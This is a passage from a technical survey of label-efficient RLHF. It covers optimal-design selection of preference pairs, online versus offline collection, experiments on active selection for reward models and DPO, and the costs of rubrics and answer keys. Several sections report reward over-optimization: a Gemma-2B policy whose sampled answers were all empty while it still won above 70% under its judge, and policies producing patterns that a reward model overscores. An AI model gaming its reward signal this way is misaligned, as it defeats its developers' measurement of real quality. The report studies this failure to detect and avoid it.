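$$\kappa^2\, p(1-p)\, zz^\top, \qquad p = \sigma(\kappa\, \omega\cdot z).$$

After each label, the method refits the weights, then picks the pair and annotator that together raise the determinant most. With enough labels, it reaches the highest possible determinant, which is at least as high as the one reached by choosing only the pairs or only the annotators.

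A less reliable annotator can be more informative. On a pair with a reward gap of 4, an annotator with reliability $\kappa = 1$ picks the better answer 98% of the time, and one with $\kappa = 0.6$ does so 92% of the time. The second gives 55% more information because the occasional mistakes help show how large the gap is. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that legal questions shouldn't go only to lawyers.

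That advice depends heavily on the model, which assumes that less reliable annotators want the same things as the experts and make mistakes mainly when two answers are close in quality. Annotators who don't know the law may consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, and their labels then give the reward model the wrong weights. The theory also assumes that each annotator's reliability is known, but in practice the buyer has to estimate it from earlier labels.

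### What the theorems guarantee

A theorem about active selection usually limits the suboptimality gap, which is how much reward the final policy loses by not giving the best available answer. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, measure it on the prompt where the policy does worst. Their algorithm, APO, refits the weights after every label and then asks about the pair with the most uncertain reward gap, from any prompt. After $n$ labels, the suboptimality gap is at most about

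$$d\sqrt{h/n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $h$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many labels. Lopsided pairs weaken the guarantee a great deal: $h$ is about 57 when rewards can differ by 4 and nearly 3,000 when they can differ by 8.

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all but one of the prompts depend on the same feature, and the remaining prompt depends partly on another. A small random sample almost certainly misses that prompt, and the reward model then ranks its two answers in the wrong order. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time.

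The example has limited significance because the policy is wrong on only one prompt in 10,000. The mistake lowers reward by about 9.2 units on that prompt but by only 0.0009 on average. The loss on that prompt matters if a developer is worried about rare, dangerous requests, but a developer who wants a generally pleasant assistant can mostly ignore it. The random sampler would also find this unusual prompt if developers grouped similar prompts and sampled from every group.

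Other methods choose all the pairs before anyone labels them, which suits vendors who schedule work weeks ahead. Dope, an algorithm by Mukherjee and colleagues, computes the D-optimal shares once and samples pairs in those proportions. Its worst squared prediction error falls as $d^2/n$. For rankings of $K$ answers, the bound also contains a factor of $K^6$, which the researchers suspect is too pessimistic. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) addresses the related problem of choosing which answers to rank together. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four answers from 100, so its method searches for a D-optimal design without listing every combination.

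Scheid and colleagues prove that ODPO, their method for choosing pairs in advance, has a worst-case suboptimality gap of about $d/\sqrt n$. They also prove a lower bound showing that no method can improve on that worst-case rate, even if it waits for each label before choosing the next pair. But the constants in the two bounds are 30 and about 0.0017, a factor of nearly 18,000 even ignoring the logarithm. Since the gap can't exceed 2 in this setting, the upper bound is uninformative until $n$ is well above $225d^2$, which is 133 million labels for the smallest GPT-2. Such bounds help compare methods as budgets grow, but they are too loose for deciding how many labels to buy.

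Tasks with many steps pose another problem, because a developer can only ask about sequences of actions that a policy has produced. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) draws a set of reward weights at random from those that fit the labels so far, trains a policy for those weights and compares its behaviour with that of another policy. The final policy's gap is about $\sqrt{hd^3/n}$, worse than APO's by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

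The more practical version collects a batch of unlabelled pairs until labelling them all would increase $\det M$ by a set factor. It then labels the most informative pairs and stops when $\det M$ reaches the value it would have had if every pair in the batch had been labelled once. Picking pairs one at a time achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in $\log\det M$ for the same number of labels. The proof assumes that the developer can train a nearly optimal policy for any reward weights, and the method requires this training in every round. With a large language model, the training could cost far more than the method saves on labels.

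### Guarantees that depend on the problem

The bounds above cover the hardest problem of a given size, and most real problems are easier. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a bound that adapts to the difficulty. They want the reward model to pick the right winner in every pair, so they divide the uncertainty about each reward gap by the size of the gap itself. The main term in the number of labels is

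$$\rho^* = \min_{s}\, \max_z \frac{z^\top M_s^{-1} z}{(\omega\cdot z)^2},$$

where $M_s$ is the information matrix per label for shares $s$. If the reward gaps are bounded, no method that works on every problem of this kind can improve on this term by more than a constant factor.

Zhao and Jun also offer a simpler rule. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 1 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A G-optimal method would choose the first pair because its range is wider, even though the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the second because its range includes zero. In a constructed case with $d$ separate features, one of which has a small weight $\varepsilon$, a G-optimal method needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels and theirs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

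However, half of those 200 labels go to a pair whose answers differ in reward by only 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, about 99% of the labels would go to a difference that users would hardly notice. Identifying every winner correctly makes sense for a reward model that has to rank answers finely, but it is a poor goal for most policies. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that they haven't established how their goal relates to the quality of the finished model.

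The algorithm with the proof also has to buy new labels in its last step for every pair it chose in the main rounds, because its confidence bound doesn't hold when the choice of pairs depends on earlier answers. A developer would be more likely to use the simpler rule, which doesn't repeat the labels but lacks the general guarantee.

### Accurate rewards or a good policy

A reward model can be accurate on most pairs and still lead to a bad policy. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the error in the estimated weights kept falling as labels accumulated, but the policy that picked the highest-scoring answer did not improve. Such a policy is prone to over-optimization where labels are sparse. Liu and colleagues instead choose a policy by a cautious estimate of its reward, the lowest value consistent with the labels. Under their assumptions, the suboptimality gap then shrinks as $1/\sqrt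 n$. This changes how the developer uses the labels, but the design still spreads them to learn the reward everywhere.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, build the policy into the choice of labels. They minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(S M^{-1}), \qquad S = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\Phi(x,y)\big],$$

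where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The matrix $S$ measures how much each feature varies among the answers that the policy is likely to give. If all those answers are equally polite, an error in the politeness weight can't change which one the policy prefers, so the criterion ignores it. When every feature varies equally and independently, the criterion reduces to A-optimality.

In the parcel example, suppose a template fixes the level of detail, so only politeness varies. A label on the trade-off pair then lowers the relevant variance only from 0.100 to 0.098, although it raises the determinant by 52.5%. If the template fixed politeness instead, the same label would lower the relevant variance from 0.5 to 0.34. A developer should therefore sample answers from the current policy before deciding which comparisons are informative.

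Du and colleagues also allow for labels from a biased model judge. If the judge favors long answers and the better answer in most of the chosen pairs is also longer, you can't tell from the labels whether its choices reflect quality or length. Their method subtracts the information that the two explanations share. In the simplest case, with one weight for quality and one for the judge's bias, a correlation of 0.75 between them removes 56% of the information about quality. Even a judge that seems unbiased on a random sample can cause problems, because active selection may pick mostly pairs on which its errors are in the same direction. The adjustment needs a good description of the judge's bias, and Du and colleagues show that errors in this description can make their design worse than one without the adjustment.

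When the policy supplies the answers to compare, a poor sampling rule can stop it from improving. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines methods that favour answers whose reward might be high. One of them, VPO, draws both answers from the current policy. In a case with one good answer and two equally bad ones, early bad luck can leave the good answer out of the comparisons. The policy then favours the two bad answers because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain, and this uncertainty never shrinks because they are compared only with each other. With a reward range ten times $\beta$, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays well short of the best policy for about 11,000 rounds.

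Comparing every new answer with one from a fixed reference policy can also fail, because if the reference is bad, the new answer nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which improves along with it. The total reward lost over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. They prove this for a single question with a fixed list of possible answers, a much simpler setting than training a language model.

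### What the theory leaves out

Most of these results assume that the features stay fixed, but developers usually train the whole reward model. Each round of training changes $\Phi$ and therefore every $z$, so a pair that looked informative under the old features may not be under the new ones. The developer can recompute the matrix after each round, but the guarantees no longer apply. If the features can't express what people want, more labels move the reward model towards the best fit to the chosen pairs, which may fit other pairs poorly. An actively chosen set is then riskier than a random one because it is less like the prompts that users send.

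When pairs are chosen in batches, the 1,000 ranked most informative may be near copies of one another. The practical version of APO scores all the candidates and takes the highest in each batch, and Liu and colleagues' batch method does much the same. Neither accounts for overlap within a batch. A developer can do so by adding each chosen pair's expected information to $M$ before choosing the next, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do. This requires an estimate of $p$ but not the label itself. A contract with six weekly deliveries would still give the developer five chances to update the estimates.

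Disagreement between annotators is harder to deal with. The models here allow people to differ in reliability but assume that they all share the same weights. If half the annotators want brief replies and the other half want long ones, their labels split about evenly between very different answers, and the formula rates such pairs as highly informative. The developer could keep buying labels on a question that has no single answer. The developer could detect this problem by having a few such pairs labelled several times and checking whether the same people always choose the same side.

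None of these methods gives a rule for dividing money between demonstrations and preferences, although both can be put on the same scale. If a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have written, as Jeon and colleagues model it, it adds $\kappa^2$ times the covariance of the features over those options to the information matrix. With only two options, this reduces to the formula for a comparison. But the matrix measures only the information a demonstration gives about the reward weights, while SFT uses the demonstration to change the policy's answers directly. A demonstration that trains the model to show its working can therefore be worth buying even if it gives no new information about which answers people prefer.

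## Whether active and online collection save labels in practice

Proofs about active selection usually assume fixed features and a simple reward, so they can't show how many labels the method would save on a real language model. Experiments can measure the saving, but their results range from tenfold to none. These results are hard to compare because some experiments combine two changes that a developer could make separately.

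In offline collection, annotators compare answers from a fixed starting model. In online collection, they compare answers from the policy as it changes during training, which reduces reward shift, the gap between the answers in the reward model's training data and those the current policy produces. Active selection is a separate change in which annotators label the answer pairs expected to be most informative instead of random ones. Online collection needs annotators who are available throughout training, while active selection mainly needs extra computation.

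### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

The largest measured saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT and used 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science. Each prompt supplied one pair of answers and one label. They compared four algorithms:

- The offline algorithm collects every label on answers from the starting model, then trains a reward model, then optimizes the policy.
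- The periodic algorithm stops after every 25,600 labels and retrains both models on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
- The online algorithm updates both models after every 64 labels. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a random two of them get a label.
- Information-directed exploration works like the online algorithm but chooses which two of the 16 answers to label.

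Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small constant, called an affirmative nudge, to their policy update. Without the nudge, the update pushes an answer up or down in proportion to $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that the answer beats the other one in its pair. If $p$ is 0.7 for the better answer, it gets a push of 0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. Adding a nudge of 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, changes the pushes to 0.25 and −0.15, so training raises good answers more than it lowers bad ones. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse but produced a worse policy.

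To choose pairs for labeling, information-directed exploration adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. For each of the 120 possible pairs among 16 answers, every network predicts the chance that one answer beats the other. The algorithm then requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If half the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would improve the networks little because they all already rate the pair as a toss-up.

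One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a label would help settle which answer is correct.

Information-directed exploration matched the offline algorithm's performance with fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for the offline algorithm. At $1.30 a label, that would reduce the labeling cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000.

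### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold figure includes the effects of both timing and selection. If $n$ is the number of labels that each algorithm needs to reach the same win rate, then

$$\frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{directed}}} = \frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{online}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{online}}}{n_{\text{directed}}}.$$

The second factor on the right is the saving from selection. In the win-rate curves, the periodic and online algorithms both do much better than the offline one, and information-directed exploration does best. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also concludes that the two simpler algorithms help but don't match information-directed exploration. Both factors are therefore greater than one, and selection alone accounts for less than the full saving. For example, if online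 collection cut the labels needed to a third, selection would contribute a further factor of about 3.3. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier research on active exploration at two to five times.

Comparing the online algorithm with information-directed exploration is a good test of selection, since both draw 16 answers per prompt and update the policy in the same way. Comparing the offline and online algorithms is a weaker test of timing, because the online version also has the nudge and trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 answers instead of a random pair. Comparing the offline and periodic algorithms is a cleaner test, because their recipes are nearly the same. But the periodic policy first changes after 25,600 labels, so it can't save any labels at the 20,000-label point where the researchers measured the tenfold gain.

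This limits what a buyer can expect from a vendor. Collecting 200,000 labels in batches of 64 requires more than 3,000 updates, and each must finish before annotators can see the next answers. A contract with six weekly deliveries is much closer to the periodic algorithm. Shorter periods improve results, according to the researchers, but require more retraining. A company that collects choices from its own users could update much more often.

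### The simulator and the thousandfold projection

A simulator labelled all of these pairs instead of people. It scored both answers with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, then picked a winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probability. The same simulator computed the win rates on 1,000 held-out prompts, so an algorithm that learned the simulator's quirks faster would get a higher win rate even if people didn't prefer its answers.

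The simulator is much larger than the Gemma model, so its choices are probably too complex for the policy's reward model to copy exactly. This makes the test more realistic, but the simulated choices still follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the ensemble assumes the same model. Real annotators get tired, and they may share misconceptions about exactly the pairs that the networks disagree on.

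The researchers also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. To get this number, they fitted each win-rate curve with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows as $n^{\,b_{\text{directed}}/b_{\text{offline}} - 1}$. For it to rise from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be roughly twice as large for information-directed exploration as for the offline algorithm.

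The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, and it assumes that both win rates keep climbing towards 100%. If they levelled off at 90%, a huge ratio between the label counts could correspond to a tiny difference in quality. The thousandfold saving is therefore a guess about the shape of two curves and a poor basis for any budget, whereas the tenfold saving was measured, though in a simulator.

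No one seems to have independently replicated the results yet. Doing so from the paper alone would be hard because the researchers chose not to include enough detail.

### An earlier test of selection alone

Members of the same group had found a tenfold saving two years earlier, in a simpler experiment where timing could not affect the result. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each test prompt, the language model generated 100 answers and the system returned the one with the highest predicted reward. A simulator again supplied the labels and the final scores.

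The best selection rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks one network at random from an ensemble of ten and takes the answer, out of 100, that this network scores highest. It then picks networks again until one scores a different answer highest, and the two answers form the pair to be labelled. Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to reach a quality that took 30,000 labels with random pairs.

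Labelling the pair with the most uncertain result, the rule the group adopted in 2026, did well early in this experiment but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest it wastes labels on refining the scores of answers already known to be poor. This waste may matter less when the policy is also being trained, because an improving policy produces fewer poor answers.

### Random pairs in online DPO

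*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent saving from active selection. The study trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh answers from the current policy. Both training versions collected labels online, so they differed only in selection.

Their selection method has two steps. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, those to which the policy gives its sampled answers low probability on average. From these, it picks the pairs with the largest margin,

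$$|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities under DPO. This is nearly the opposite of choosing uncertain pairs. A large margin means that the policy already strongly favours one answer, so the label is very informative if the policy is wrong but adds little if it is right.

The researchers used 10,000 examples for each task and ran every combination of model and judge three times. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5. The table gives some of the results. Win rates are against the SFT model, and changes in average accuracy on standard benchmarks are in percentage points.

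| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instruction following, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
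| Instruction following, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instruction following, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

On harmlessness and instruction following, selected pairs gave the higher average win rate in only 9 of 21 combinations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, random pairs gave a win rate four to seven points higher with all three GPT-5 judges. With two of those judges, the model trained on selected pairs did slightly worse than the SFT model it started from.

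The collapses would not have been visible from win rates alone. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the model's win rate under that judge was above 70%. This extreme case of over-optimization shows why teams should read sampled answers during online training.

Oh and colleagues think selection offers some protection against such collapses, because it kept Gemma-2B's accuracy stable on harmlessness, but the evidence is thin. With the Beaver judge, random pairs lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs. One run that lost 28 points and two that barely changed would produce almost exactly those numbers. On instruction following, selection failed to prevent collapses in several cases, and with Llama and the DeBERTa judge it did much worse than random pairs.

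### What selection costs

Selection lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 8.95 to 180.93 seconds on one GPU, a factor of 20.2. The added cost in dollars is still small when people provide the labels. If a GPU costs $4 an hour and each cycle covers 64 labels, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, or $0.003 per label.

Let $c$ be the price of a label and $e$ the extra computing per label. Selection pays for itself if it reduces the number of labels by a fraction greater than

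$$\frac{e}{c+e}.$$

The threshold is 0.3% for a human label at $1 and 75% for a model-made label at $0.001. The slowdown is therefore a strong objection to selection when a model labels the data, but a weak one when people do. It also adds about seven and a half hours to a run with 10,000 labels, which matters if annotators have to wait for each batch. Larger models would increase both the cost and the delay.

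Selected labels may also be harder to reuse. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, took two versions of Gemma-2B that had received different SFT data and trained both on the same three sets of preference labels. The set that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. Labels chosen to suit a developer's current model may therefore be less useful for training the next one, whereas a random sample isn't tailored to either model.

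### The choice between DPO and a reward model

The results probably conflict in part because pairs that are useful for training a reward model can be poor for DPO. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models, used several rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had another model judge the answers. They then used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The answers stayed fixed, so the experiment tested selection without online collection.

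| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain from DPO, in points | Gain for the reward model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain result | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the researchers treat differences below 0.8 points there, and below 2 points for reward models, as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pair gave DPO about a third of the gain from random pairs, but for the reward model it did at least as well as random pairs. This makes both the saving at Google DeepMind, which used a reward model, and the failure in online DPO more plausible. When Asghari and colleagues trained the policy without a reward model, their best version did only somewhat better than the offline algorithm.

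Choosing the largest plausible gap worked much better for DPO. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, it beat random pairs with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues argue that clear differences give DPO a less noisy signal than comparisons between two strong answers. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the rejected answer mattered little. The answer pools may explain the difference, since answers from 30 very different models vary more than the five per prompt that Pan and colleagues compared.

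As the last row shows, the best dataset for DPO needed no labels, because it was built by assuming that the larger Qwen model's answer was better. This shortcut did badly for reward models and for two alternatives to DPO, and it can't teach a preference that the larger model doesn't share. But a sixfold saving on labels is less impressive for common tasks, where the developer may not need to buy them.

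### The selection rule and the pool of answers

A good selection rule can still help DPO. Lin and colleagues applied the idea behind the information matrix to the policy itself. They replaced fixed features with the gradient of the implied reward, which describes how the policy's parameters would have to change to raise an answer's score. Their method picks the pair of answers whose gradients differ most in directions that earlier labels haven't covered. It updates the matrix after every choice so that a batch doesn't fill up with near copies.

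In each round, the method chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs, formed by pairing three answers to each of 1,000 prompts. It generally achieved higher rewards than random selection on summaries and long answers to questions, in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. One reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the results, as the simulators did in the two Google DeepMind studies. The study's version of APO, the algorithm by Das and colleagues, never received fresh answers from the updated policy, so its poor results could reflect when the answers were generated as well as how the pairs were selected.

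They also tested a margin rule like the one in the online DPO study. It did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama 2. They argue that a large margin early in training often reflects a mistake by the policy, and correcting it teaches a lot. Later, they say, the policy is usually right about such pairs, so labels on them are wasted. This fits the poor results of Oh and colleagues, who used only that type of rule and acknowledge that others might work better.

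Rules that rely on uncertainty also need a good estimate of it. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, active selection clearly beat random selection when the estimates came from an ensemble, but not when they came from dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and treats the changes in its predictions as uncertainty. A team that replaces an ensemble with a method that needs less compute may therefore gain nothing from active selection.

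The size of the pool matters because a selection rule can only choose among the answers that were generated. The 2024 experiment drew 100 answers per prompt, which form 4,950 pairs, while the 2026 one drew 16. Oh and colleagues suspect that random pairs did so well in their study because a modern policy's answers are already varied and relevant, so selection adds little.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to online DPO for answers unlike those in past comparisons, which keeps the policy from abandoning such answers after they lose a few comparisons by chance. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines. This result favours active exploration, but it doesn't replicate the tenfold saving because the method changes how the policy generates answers instead of choosing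 among them.

The length of training is a weaker explanation for the conflict. Both Google DeepMind studies found that the saving grew with the number of labels, so a test with 10,000 examples might end too early to show much of it. But the gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback* appeared within 10,000 labels, and *ActiveDPO* labelled only 50 pairs per round. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data, so these savings may not carry over to a frontier model.

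### The comparison that would decide

A decisive experiment would vary timing and selection separately:

| | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the starting model | Baseline | Effect of selection alone |
| Answers from the current policy | Effect of timing alone | Effect of both |

A direct test would run all four versions twice, once with DPO and once with a reward model and policy optimization. Every version would start from the same SFT model, draw the same number of answers per prompt, and use the same protection against collapse. One group of people would provide the labels and another would judge the finished models. The test would report how many labels each version needs to reach the same win rate, over several runs. None of these studies ran such a test, which would cost well over $100,000 with 20,000 human labels per version.

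A team with a reward model can test active selection more cheaply by choosing half of each batch at random and half actively. It trains one reward model on the randomly chosen labels and another on the actively chosen ones, then compares them on a separate set of randomly chosen human labels. The final model can still use all the training labels. But the test can detect only a large saving. If the logarithm in the formula from Anthropic's early helpfulness data is natural, a tenfold saving in labels corresponds to about 3.5 points of accuracy and a twofold saving to about one point. With 1,000 test labels, the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 1.4 points.

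## Prompts for policy optimization: how many, which, and at what human cost

A developer who trains a reward model still needs prompts to train the policy. OpenAI got these almost free from its customers when it trained InstructGPT. But a prompt for a legal or medical task can now cost hundreds of dollars, because an expert has to write instructions for scoring the answers.

### What people have to supply with each prompt

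The human cost depends on how the developer scores the rollouts. A reward model needs only the prompt, while an automatic check also needs an answer key. Keys cost little when problems come from an examination with published answers, but if a problem is new, someone has to work out the answer. A mathematician who earns $90 an hour and takes 20 minutes adds $30 to the prompt's cost, and a second solver who confirms the answer adds another $30. Tasks with no single right answer need a rubric, which takes expert time.

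For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each, which comes to about $29.50 per rubric at $100 an hour. Longer tasks cost far more. Experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task for *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, writing the prompt and a rubric of 15 to 60 criteria, then marking three answers against it. Reviewers flagged 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage, so checking is a significant part of the cost. Each task costs $1,000 to $2,000 at $100 an hour, or $4,000 to $8,000 at the $400 an hour that PYMNTS found for attorneys.

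Market prices are in the same range. Several of the 18 industry people Barber and Denain interviewed said a reinforcement-learning task costs $200 to $2,000, and one said $20,000 was rare but possible. An agent task may also need a simulated workplace. A copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a product like Slack about $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Over 200 tasks, the website copy adds $100 per task and the Slack copy adds $1,500.

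| What comes with the prompt | Who makes it | Cost per prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric for a clinical case | Clinicians | $29.50 | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* |
| Rubric for a clinical case | A model | $0.02 | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* |
| Task with an automatic grader | Specialist vendors | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Professional task, rubric and marked answers | Experts at $100 an hour | $1,000 to $2,000 | *ProfBench* |

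Other model-written rubrics are similarly cheap. *RULER* (2026) paid $0.0655 per prompt for rubrics on vector drawings, including an ideal drawing for each, and *RubiCap* (2026) paid $0.013 per image for rubrics on captions. In the clinical study, the model-written rubrics ranked AI systems about as well as the clinicians' rubrics did, but ranking finished systems is easier than training one. A policy gets thousands of attempts to find what a rubric omits, so a rubric that is good enough for evaluation may still be too weak for policy optimization.

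### When more prompts add nothing

Developers can cheaply collect millions of prompts that have no answer keys or rubrics, but adding more doesn't always improve the model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million, and the trained model got no better.

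Their reward model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference, with 0.5 meaning that the two were equally good. The reference was the correct solution for reasoning problems and the best of several answers from the SFT model for other tasks. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that the reward model scored too highly. This was more common at higher scores.

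The researchers then normalized scores within each domain, kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, and retrained on these plus the original million. The score of a model with about 150 billion parameters rose from 34.0 to 35.1 on the harder of their two test sets. When they also trained on code and mathematics first, it reached 35.4. Human evaluators gave the combined method a higher overall score, 67.6 against 64.4. In tests on a 25-billion-parameter model, keeping 10% of the new prompts worked better than keeping 20% or 50%.

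This filter needs no human labels, so any team with a reward model can try it. A low score can mean that a prompt is hard or merely that the reward model is difficult to exploit on it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The gain is modest for a search through 5 million prompts, consistent with the weak returns to extra prompts that Hou and colleagues found with a fixed reward model.

Shen and colleagues' results also give a reason to pay for answer keys. On tasks with automatic checks, such as running code, test scores rose throughout training. With a reward model that saw the correct solution, they rose until about step 2,800. With a reward model that did not see it, they rose only until about step 2,100 and then fell. An answer key therefore lets the policy train longer before it over-optimizes, even on prompts that a reward model could score without one.

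### Choosing the hardest tenth

If each prompt needs a paid key, a developer has to choose which prompts to buy. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested whether difficulty is a good guide:

1. Sample several answers to every prompt from the model before training, and record the share that are correct. They drew 5 samples per problem for grade-school maths and 10 for a puzzle about tracking seven objects as people swap them.
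2. Choose 10% of the pool: the prompts with the lowest success rates, the highest, those nearest the middle, or a random set.
3. Train with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using one prompt and eight rollouts per step.
4. Test on problems outside the pool.

The maths pool held 7,473 problems from GSM8K and the puzzle pool 125. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
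|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Maths | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Maths | Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Object tracking | Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

The hardest prompts gave the best results every time. The paper stresses their lead of up to 31 points over the easiest prompts, but hardly anyone would buy only easy prompts. On maths, their lead over a random set was 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a lead of only one point. The leads on object tracking are larger, but 10% of that pool is about 12 problems.

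This is probably because GRPO learns nothing from a step on which every rollout gets the same reward. Pikus and colleagues found that, on maths, rewards differed on 30 to 40% of steps with the hardest prompts, 18 to 22% with random ones and only 4 to 8% with the easiest. Every rollout soon succeeds on easy prompts, while hard ones keep producing a mix of successes and failures. Across models and selection methods, the share of steps with differing rewards explained 66% of the variation in improvement.

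A second experiment, on 1,000 maths problems, supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B reached 84% when trained only on the 409 problems it had usually got wrong, 77% with all 1,000 and 70% with the other 591. Using more prompts lowered the score here because the number of training steps was fixed, so each easy prompt replaced a useful one.

The models may have learned less mathematics than their gains suggest. A 14-billion-parameter model that gained 39.4 points must have started at 60.6% or lower, yet the older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Li's experiments scored 75.8% on the same kind of problem before Li trained it. Some of the failures were probably formatting errors. If so, some prompts counted as hard partly because the model formatted its answers badly, and a few demonstrations might have fixed that more cheaply. The evidence that hard prompts help on more difficult tests is very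 weak. On 15 competition problems, the share that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 33.3% to 40%, which is one extra problem.

The method also doesn't reduce the number of answer keys a developer has to buy, because measuring the success rate requires the key for every prompt in the pool before selection begins.

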